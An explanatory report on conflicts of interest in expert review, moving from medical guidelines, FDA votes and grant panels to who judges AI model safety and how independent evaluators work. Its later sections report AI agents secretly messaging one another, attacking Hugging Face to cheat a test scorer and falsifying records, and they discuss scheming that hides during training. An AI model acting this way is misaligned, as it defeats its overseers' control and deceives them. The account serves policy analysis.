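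Even experts who resented their reduced role agreed that an unconflicted methodologist was useful. All ten leading experts had been sceptical before the project, and six of them were more positive afterwards. In two chapters, however, the methodologist and the expert fell out, and those involved did not want to work on the next edition. Three methodologists also worried that the guidelines had suffered because some leading specialists were absent or had lost interest. Three of the interview study's five authors, including Neumann, were heavily invested in GRADE, which the researchers declared as a conflict of interest.

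Restricting an expert on one panel may also leave much of his influence intact. According to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, the college limited the role of the previous edition's first author because of his financial and intellectual conflicts. Three months after the new edition appeared, he was first author of a Canadian guide on the same subject, which Pfizer had partly funded. He also remained Accreditation Canada's main adviser on preventing clots.

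### Invited specialists at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances and activities cause cancer. Members of its working groups review the studies and decide how strong the evidence is. If a group needs the knowledge of an expert who has a conflict of interest, that expert can attend in a separate role, as an invited specialist.

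IARC's *Preliminary Short List of Participants* (2024), for a meeting on the 136th volume of its assessments, bars invited specialists from chairing the meeting or any of its subgroups, drafting text that describes or interprets cancer data, or taking part in the evaluation. They can still answer questions and write about other matters, such as how an industry uses a chemical. IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* repeats these limits for a review of lung cancer screening that finished in April 2026.

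IARC restricts experts with conflicts at an earlier stage than the chest physicians' college did. The college let them summarise the evidence, and a summary can influence readers as much as a vote can. If an expert leaves out an inconvenient study, the people who decide may never hear about it. IARC's invited specialists cannot do this because other people write up the cancer data.

The role should also be easier to enforce. The college expected people to act as full members for one recommendation, withdraw for the next, and often notice their own conflicts. IARC assigns the role before the meeting, and it applies throughout. The agency publishes participants' names and significant conflicts in advance, and invites anyone who knows of an undisclosed conflict to write to the head of the programme. An invited specialist could still persuade the working group in discussion, but everyone there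 knows to be careful.

IARC created the role of invited specialist but does not have to use it. One of its recent working groups had no invited specialists, and none of its members declared a competing interest. Some fields apparently have enough experts without conflicts if someone looks for them.

### Does a published opinion count as a conflict?

Most scientific bodies agree that owning shares in a drug company creates a conflict. They disagree about intellectual conflicts, such as when a scientist owns no shares but has argued for the company's drug for twenty years. Among the chest physicians, all the methodologists thought intellectual conflicts could cause bias, but only half of the ten leading experts did. One expert called the idea "just crap" and "just for show".

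The argument for counting such opinions is that a scientist's reputation can matter to her as much as money. One of the college's methodologists thought that intellectual conflicts might be worse than financial ones, because researchers naturally believe that they got it right. Critics of guidelines on Lyme disease make a similar argument in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, and add that panel members who cite their own research may find it easier to win grants and promotion.

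Critics of such exclusions reply that experts are supposed to reach conclusions, and that excluding everyone who has reached one would exclude most people who understand the subject. Some of the college's experts objected that the policy made their research sound like "an evil influence". They also thought the college had applied it inconsistently, since methodologists had careers invested in GRADE and in their own reviews of the evidence. Neumann largely agrees, noting that if any earlier research or publicly stated opinion had counted as a conflict, the college would have had to exclude many more people from the final discussions, including some of the methodologists it had put in charge.

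Opinions are also less suspect than money because a good study can change a scientist's mind about a drug, but not what a company pays her to promote it. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction when it let the Federal Trade Commission judge the cement industry, holding that an official with an opinion may still have an open mind.

There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023) note in *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* that researchers know comparatively little about intellectual conflicts. The Atlanta votes do not help much either, because when the researchers searched the attendees' publications, they found many financial conflicts but only two intellectual ones. The study therefore mainly shows how people with financial ties behaved.

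Scientific bodies set different limits on what they accept in a reviewer. The National Academies allow a committee member to have strong views as long as new information could change them. Members must list public statements from the past five years that take a position on a central issue, and the Academies may add people who disagree with those members. IARC asks experts to declare their public positions and has someone unconnected with a study write or check its summary.

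Other bodies restrict who can vote. For the *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society*, anyone who had written a paper used as evidence could not vote at the meeting that decided the recommendations, although the society relied on authors to declare this themselves. *Views Towards a Novel Conflict of Interest Management Approach* (Honein-Abouhaidar, El Rayes and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers of Canada's 2017 opioid guideline looked for a voting panel with no financial or intellectual conflicts.

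The most defensible rule is probably that a scientist who ran a trial should not have the final say on whether it was a good one, because she would be judging her own work. The panel loses little by excluding her from that judgement, since she can still explain what she did. The case for excluding someone who has only written that the treatment works is much weaker. In that situation, Neumann suggests a panel whose members hold different views and can challenge one another.

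A balanced panel is hard to assemble when almost everyone in a field shares the same assumption. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* criticizes a committee the Academies formed to examine whether government-funded research still needs monkeys and other primates. Of its 13 provisional members, ten had used animals in their research, and only three had expertise in the alternatives. The institute is an advocacy group with its own firm position, but its objection is reasonable. The ten may have no money at stake, but a finding that such research is unnecessary could count against methods they have used for years. Excluding them all would leave the committee without people who know what the experiments can do. The Academies could instead recruit more specialists in the alternatives, who would have the opposite bias.

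## How much do conflicts change decisions, and what does exclusion cost?

Excluding conflicted experts makes decisions more accurate only if their stakes reduce accuracy more than their knowledge improves it. Researchers have tried to measure both effects, mostly in medicine and academic science, where records show who sat on a committee and what it decided. Much of the evidence on financial conflicts concerns the outside experts who advise the FDA on medicines.

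### Votes on new drugs

In 2005, an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined how much conflicts usually matter. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned for fuller disclosure. They read the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but recusals occurred in only about 1% of committee members' appearances.

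The researchers could analyse a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug at only 76 meetings. When they recounted these votes without the conflicted members, the result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. But the recount did not reverse the majority at any meeting.

The researchers also compared members with and without ties at the same meeting. This comparison excluded unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts, which left 23 meetings. Only 11 of those included a member with a tie to the drug's maker. Members with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. The effect was clearest among members with ties to a competitor, although they might have been expected to vote against the drug.

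*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed a far larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues: relative risk of voting for the drug (95% interval) | Pham-Kanter: odds ratio for voting for the sponsor |
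|---|---|---|
| Any company affected | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | Not reported |
| Sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 1.49, if the member had ties to no other affected company |
| Competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | Not reported |
| Sponsor and competitors | Not reported | 1.16, not statistically significant |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | Not reported | 4.97 |

If a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the sponsor, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that chance to about 60%, and 4.97 raises it to about 83%. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports that Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has also put the overall effect of a sponsor tie at about ten percentage points. An increase from 50% to 60% is a relative risk of 1.2, which is within the wide interval Lurie and colleagues found for sponsor ties. The two studies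 therefore do not contradict each other on sponsor ties, since the earlier one had too few meetings to detect an effect of this size.

A rule that counts every tie equally would treat a member on one company's advisory board the same as a member who does research for several rivals. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media. Her results should apply best to committees whose members have modest stakes. When Lurie's team wrote, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so neither study provides much evidence about how people with very large stakes would vote.

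*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a newer review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether members' votes were linked to their financial ties, with some studies finding no significant link. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with a financial conflict had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

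PharmaVoice reports that 43% of 1,481 public testimonies over nine years came from people who disclosed a conflict, often that someone had paid for their travel. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) measured how common similar ties are among the patients and consumers who sit on the committees, but not how they voted.

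A free flight probably persuades few patients that a drug works. More likely, companies pay to bring patients who already believe it does.

### Companies may hire people who already agree

The same problem affects the studies of experts. Suppose half of 100 specialists think well of a drug and would vote for it 80% of the time, while the other half have doubts and would vote for it 30% of the time. The drug's maker hires 20 consultants, all from the favourable half, and the fees change nobody's mind. The consultants still vote for the drug 80% of the time, compared with 49% for the remaining 80 specialists. A researcher who saw only the votes and the fees could easily conclude that the company had bought support.

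The odd result about competitors suggests that something like this happens at the FDA. Members paid by a competitor cast 36 favourable votes, while Lurie and colleagues expected about 30 from a simulation based on how unconflicted members voted. If fees bought loyalty, these members should have cast fewer favourable votes than expected. One explanation the researchers offer is that a tie to any company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. Pham-Kanter's result for advisory boards could arise because members become loyal to the company or because the company invites people who already like its product.

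Other problems make conflicts look less harmful than they are. The FDA screens out some of the most seriously conflicted people before they can vote. It also relies on a form that members fill out themselves, as GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains. A member who leaves out a consulting contract counts as unconflicted in the data, which shrinks the measured gap between conflicted and unconflicted members.

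The clearest way to learn how money affects decisions is to randomize who receives it, much as economists did with the pay of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. A similar experiment on drug company advisers seems unlikely, because the companies would have to hire them at random.

Excluding the consultants removes a distortion if fees change votes, but if companies merely hire people who already agree with them, it removes people from one side of a scientific disagreement. In the example, support among the specialists would fall from 55% to 49%, which is an improvement only if the enthusiasts were wrong. A company could also hire its critics to get them disqualified. Hobbes's argument from fairness might still justify exclusion, but accuracy would no longer be a reason for it.

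### Guidelines and review articles

Financial ties are also associated with favourable recommendations in published documents. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, which summarise a field without a systematic search. They found that the relative risk of a favourable recommendation was 1.26 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.44) when authors had conflicts, compared with when they did not. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 documents by authors without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63 of every 100 by authors with conflicts would.

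The result is less certain for guidelines alone. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives the same estimate of 1.26 but an interval of 0.93 to 1.69, so it treats the influence of conflicts on guidelines as uncertain. The true effect could be large, or panels with conflicts could be slightly less favourable than panels without them.

Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that other differences between authors may explain part of the link, since a company can choose reviewers and consultants who already favour it. They could not establish whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations. Money should have the greatest effect where one or two authors write alone, as in a review article, because there is no panel to outvote them. This is a reason for caution about the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s decision to relax its rule, although the studies are too imprecise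 to rank the types of document by this effect.

### When reviewers know the applicant's work

To compare the harm from reviewers' bias with the benefit of their knowledge, a researcher needs to know which decisions were right. This is possible for grant applications, because scientists often publish the work they proposed even if they do not get the grant.

Li used this to study the NIH's review panels in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The more detailed figures below come from a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, and may differ somewhat from the final ones.

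The draft covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so to separate closeness from quality, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, partly because they each write the first assessments of eight to ten applications rather than one or two. Permanent and temporary members have similar records as scientists, so a citation from a permanent member should not mean that the applicant is better.

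Li measured an application's quality by counting later citations to the applicant's articles on the same subject. She used only articles published so soon after the review that the grant could not have affected them.

An additional close permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Bias accounted for about 0.5 points of that, roughly the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But panels were better at telling good applications from bad ones when a close permanent reviewer was present, and the link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger. Weak applicants could therefore lose from having a reviewer who knew their field.

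Li estimated that if panels had treated these applicants like any others, removing both the favouritism and the extra knowledge, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The estimate of this small loss uses citations to measure quality. If a whole field overrates a topic, its members will both fund and cite work on it, so their bias will look like expertise.

The estimate also leaves out some losses, because citation counts don't include research that was never done. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li says that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put newcomers off entirely. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, she explains that people who expect bias may also invest less in good research.

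Li studied reviewers who worked on similar subjects, not reviewers with money or friendships at stake. The NIH already removes an applicant's recent co-authors and colleagues from the discussion. Her result therefore supports letting specialists judge their own field after a rule has excluded those with the closest ties.

Spain had a national system that assigned professors to promotion committees by lottery and rarely enforced its conflict rules, so candidates sometimes faced their own doctoral advisers. Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as a standard deviation more research output. A weaker tie, such as having a committee member who had once examined the candidate's thesis, helped a quarter as much. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, concluded that when advisers, colleagues and co-authors judged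 candidates, their bias outweighed any useful information they had about them.

The lottery makes this evidence unusually strong, because candidates could not choose a committee that included their friends. An earlier draft, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, found that candidates promoted with the help of a weak tie were later more productive than others who were promoted, which suggests that the evaluator had known something useful about them. Candidates promoted through a strong tie had worse research records. Together, the Spanish and American results support excluding people with close personal ties and keeping people who merely know the work.

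Researchers usually have to wait years to see which candidates did well. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) proposes a quicker way to distinguish inside knowledge from favouritism. If evaluators know things about a candidate that are not on the CV, their decisions should look more random to someone who sees only the CV. Favouritism alone would make success more likely without adding this apparent randomness.

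Reviewers can be harsher on proposals close to their own field. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* describes an experiment at an American medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals. They gave lower scores to proposals nearer their own expertise. They did not know who had written the proposals, so personal dislike cannot explain the result. Specialists may notice more faults. A panel that used specialists' scores for some proposals and outsiders' scores for others would then put the proposals scored by specialists at a disadvantage.

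Rivalry can have the same effect. In several funding rounds that *Community review* analyses, 65% of the reviewers had applied for the same money, and they scored other projects significantly lower than reviewers who had not applied. They also knew less about those projects, and scores rose slightly with expertise, so this may explain part of the gap. Still, the result gives some support to the National Science Foundation's concern about reviewers who score their own institution's competitors.

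### What a committee loses without its experts

In 2005, an FDA committee backed muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, after considering whether it could harm the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

A committee could replace a cardiologist who has a conflict with one who doesn't. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees had kept the share of voters with conflicts at or below 20%, and argued that the others could do so with more effort. Their argument is plausible for cardiology, a large field, but less so for a rare disease.

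There is good evidence that better experts make better choices, though it comes from people with no particular stake in the outcome. Italy requires academics to pass a national assessment before they can become associate or full professors. The ministry draws the five members of each committee at random from eligible volunteers. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) compares committees that happened to get stronger researchers with committees that did not.

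Replacing an average evaluator with one whose publication record was a standard deviation above average lowered a candidate's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, from 37%. But the new associate professors whom committees with a stronger evaluator approved were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, compared with a baseline of 17%, and they received more citations. The other committee members also wrote longer and more detailed reports, perhaps to impress their colleague.

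These benefits are modest, and prominent researchers may partly be choosing people who do the kind of work that gets cited. The study also compares stronger and weaker professors, all of whom knew the discipline. Replacing an expert with someone from outside the field would probably do more harm.

Exclusion also increases the work for those who remain. Serving on an Italian committee for two years reduced a professor's publications by about a fifth of a typical year's output, and the strongest researchers were less likely to volunteer again. If a conflict rule removes half of a small field, the other half has to serve twice as often. Some will refuse, so the rule's burden will grow after the first year.

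### Does disclosure let people correct for bias?

An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, suggests that people who receive advice have difficulty working out how far a conflict of interest has shifted it. If they could do so, they could correct for the bias and still use the expert's knowledge.

Students in the experiment estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had a closer look, advised them. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high, and some of the estimators they advised were told about this incentive.

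Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict the estimator knew about suggested about $24. Estimators discounted advice when they knew of a conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure reduced the estimators' earnings and increased the advisers'. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

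Later work found that disclosure can help when advisers can choose whether to accept a conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice. More of them turned the conflict down when they would have to disclose it, so that they could tell people they had none. The advice improved because there were fewer conflicts, and recipients did not have to correct for anything.

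Disclosure should therefore help when experts can avoid the conflict, for instance by refusing a consulting contract. The coin experiment applies better when the conflict is unavoidable and the recipient cannot check the advice, as with many patients. It probably overstates the danger for professional committees, because their members will meet again and can question each other's reasoning. The students in the experiment were anonymous and had no reputation to lose.

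### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation can show why conflicted experts sometimes judge better than neutral outsiders and sometimes worse. The numbers here are invented. Suppose evaluators estimate how much benefit a treatment provides. Each person's estimate is wrong by some amount, which has two parts. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average, measured by its standard deviation. A standard formula combines them:

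mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and a lower total is better. In this example, the conflicted expert has a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the neutral non-expert has no bias but a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Who decides | Conflicted experts | Neutral non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 |
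| Average of nine, with independent noise | 0.25 + 0.09/9 = 0.26 | 0 + 0.64/9 = 0.07 |
| Average of nine, if the non-experts also share an error of 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.36 + 0.64/9 = 0.43 |

One conflicted expert does better than one neutral non-expert. With nine of each, the neutral panel does far better, because averaging removes most of the noise but none of a bias that all the experts share. Even three neutral non-experts would beat three conflicted experts, by 0.21 to 0.28.

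The order can reverse again if the non-experts all make the same mistake, for example by relying on the same misleading summary or misunderstanding the same technical point. Ignorance can then push them all in one direction, just as a stake in the outcome could. A shared error of 0.4 would still leave them ahead, with a total of 0.23, but at 0.6 they would do worse than the conflicted experts.

Reviewers on real panels are also less independent than the calculation assumes. In two experiments, *Conservatism Gets Funded?* found that reviewers changed their scores after seeing other experts' scores, and that low scores lowered theirs more than high scores raised them. One harsh reviewer's mistake can therefore spread to the rest of the panel, and adding more reviewers will not average it away.

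The direction of the experts' biases matters too. If five of ten experts lean towards the treatment by 0.5 and the other five lean against it by 0.5, the biases cancel and the error falls to 0.009. A balanced panel relies on this cancellation, which fails if both sides lean the same way, as the FDA advisers with ties to competitors seem to have done.

Finally, readers may be able to correct for a bias. Subtracting exactly 0.5 from the nine experts' average would cut their error from 0.26 to 0.01, far below the neutral panel's. But if disclosure leads the experts to exaggerate by 0.9, as it did with some of the students' advisers, and readers subtract only 0.2, a bias of 0.7 remains and the error rises to 0.50.

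Whether to exclude conflicted experts therefore depends on whether the people on each side share an error, its direction, and whether anyone can correct it. NIH reviewers come from different specialities and favour different applicants, so their biases may partly cancel, which fits Li's finding that their expertise is worth keeping. If every specialist in a treatment consults for the company that sells it, no opposing bias cancels theirs. Adding more of them would then make the panel look more authoritative but not make it much more accurate.

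## Who decides on AI safety today, and what do they stand to gain?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as developers, make most of the decisions about whether those models are safe. They own the models, employ many of the people who understand them best and control who else may examine them. Outside experts run tests, and a few new laws will require audits, but nearly every outsider first needs something from a developer, such as access, money or computing power.

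| Decision | Who decides | What they stand to gain or lose | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The developer's executives, under its board | Revenue, share value and their lead over competitors | Not in advance. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market later. |
| Judging that a model has crossed a danger threshold | The developer, relying on tests by its staff | A finding can mean delay and costly safeguards, and many staff own shares | Outside evaluators and government institutes, if the developer gives them access |
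| Certifying compliance with safety rules | Mostly the developer, with auditors taking over some of the work from 2028 | Auditors want repeat business and continued access | Yes, but few organisations can do it |
| Advising government | Officials, expert panels and company engineers | Investments, future jobs and their employers' interests | Usually |

### Releasing a model

An executive who delays a release gives up revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. Executives who own shares in the company also lose as shareholders. In the United States, developers do not need government approval before they release a model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model, but the Commission does not approve models in advance either.

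Some developers have created internal bodies with less to gain. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. These bodies are the closest thing inside a developer to a reviewer without a conflict of interest, but both learn about a model mainly from the company's own staff.

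Many of those staff have a stake too, because developers pay safety researchers partly in shares. The National Academies would normally keep someone off a committee for owning $15,000 of stock in an affected company. A safety researcher with $1.5 million of her employer's stock (an invented figure) would own a hundred times that. She also has reasons to report danger, since finding it is her job and a disaster could make the shares worthless. But she would lose from a delay right away, while the disaster may never happen.

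Developers also use models for their own research and software, so decisions about internal use matter as well as decisions about public release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a model meant only for internal use may not undergo the outside tests that normally come before a launch. The main model behind the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

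### Who says a model has become dangerous?

Large developers publish safety frameworks in which they name dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody carry out a major cyberattack, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. The developer writes the framework, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. On Thompson's account, this much discretion makes a conflict of interest more serious.

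Developers keep similar discretion over whether to involve outsiders. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate" in their frameworks, and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, likewise recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that offers outside testing of safeguards if the developer thinks a release warrants it and "if high quality third-party testing is available". The review scored that framework 25% on its commitment to having third parties repeat the developer's evaluations.

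The availability condition works like a loose rule of necessity, since the developer may judge its own model if nobody else can. But a court that relies on necessity normally explains why no substitute exists, and the parties can dispute the explanation. Here the developer alone decides whether a good enough evaluator is available. It also influences the answer, because it controls the time and information evaluators need to test a model well. Developers have reportedly restricted what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded results at very short notice (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

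A second opinion would be useful even if developers were impartial. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) in a model the company calls Hacker-Opus. Yet Charnock and colleagues recount that the same model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

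The obvious substitutes are third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. METR, a research nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do without human help. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone create a biological weapon. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Irregular, a security company, tests their hacking ability.

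METR, SecureBio and Irregular handle money differently. METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, although it accepts free credits for running their models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, discloses which arrangement applies, and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Irregular is a commercial business that raised $80 million from investors in 2025 and has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has the most ordinary financial stake of the three. Charitable donors pay for much of the remaining work, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient.

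An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access to the developer's models. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, which soon leaves the evaluator with little to report about new models. The most useful access is also the hardest to get. Apollo Research has warned that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing something else, can increase during training and then disappear from view. A test of the finished model would miss them, so an evaluator would need earlier versions, which only the developer can provide.

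*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish what they find, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An evaluator that publishes freely but depends on credits the developer can withdraw meets the first condition but fails the third. The paper cites earlier research which found that people who rely on industry's computing resources feel pressure to avoid awkward findings even when nobody censors them.

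### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to protect themselves with a common standard, AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured speakers from METR, SecureBio, the think tank RAND and other organisations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible independent evaluation needs:

- access that at least lets evaluators put whatever questions they like to the model, and ideally lets them study its internal workings;
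- enough computing power and time to explore, rather than run one fixed test;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results;
- a public account of the methods.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and applies it in its own work. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, so SecureBio lets no developer control its work, through money or otherwise, and discloses its funding and other relevant conflicts. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, because someone might get around the filters after release. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information. They are not allowed to remove a result for making the model look bad, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. If SecureBio had too little access, it says so in the report.

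AEF-1 cannot force a developer to grant anything. If the developer offers less than the standard requires, an evaluator can turn down the work, or do it and publish the shortcomings. Refusing protects the evaluator's reputation but may leave the developer as the only judge. METR faced much the same problem when it investigated OpenAI.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

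METR wanted AI companies to let outsiders lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data (described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). On 28 July, METR published an outline of what such an investigation could cover. The next day, it reached an agreement with OpenAI to join an inquiry the company was already running.

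Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked in OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test had encouraged them. The first six closely matched METR's outline, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

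The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, as well as the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out in a draft that these were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To check this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

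That was a real test of whether OpenAI had held evidence back, and OpenAI passed it. Other things METR could not check:

- It could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and had to ask for data.
- It did not examine the agents' use of similar message boards during training, which went back to May, or their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.
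- It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the team overlooked for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had presented a misleading picture. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that the attacking agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small experiment.

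OpenAI agreed that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

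METR was unusually frank about its own conflict of interest. It explained in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these concerns had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its main claims. METR had taken no fee, yet the pressure that Adan and colleagues describe still affected it.

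A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The complaint is fair about the terms, but it undervalues what METR achieved. METR's report contained much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, and it explained its limits fully enough for readers to allow for them. The larger weakness is the scope, because METR had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its fixes would work, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered.

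### Government institutes

Government institutes do not need fees or investors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

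These governments also have a stake, because they want AI to help their economies. The network says it exists partly to "support confident adoption", and a finding that a popular model is unsafe would not help adoption. Vermeule thinks people too readily call this kind of institutional interest a conflict, since no official profits personally. It seems a weaker temptation than a developer's, but it could still influence which tests an institute runs and how it words the results.

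Few of the institutes can replace a developer's own testers. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record that they ran a model. They contributed knowledge the others lacked, but they might not have been able to repeat the test if they had doubted the result.

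### Europe's exception for a failed search

The EU comes closest to having a written rule of necessity for AI safety. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it.

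The Code makes two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process. The other applies if the developer cannot appoint a qualified independent evaluator despite starting its search early and promptly notifying the candidates it found. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

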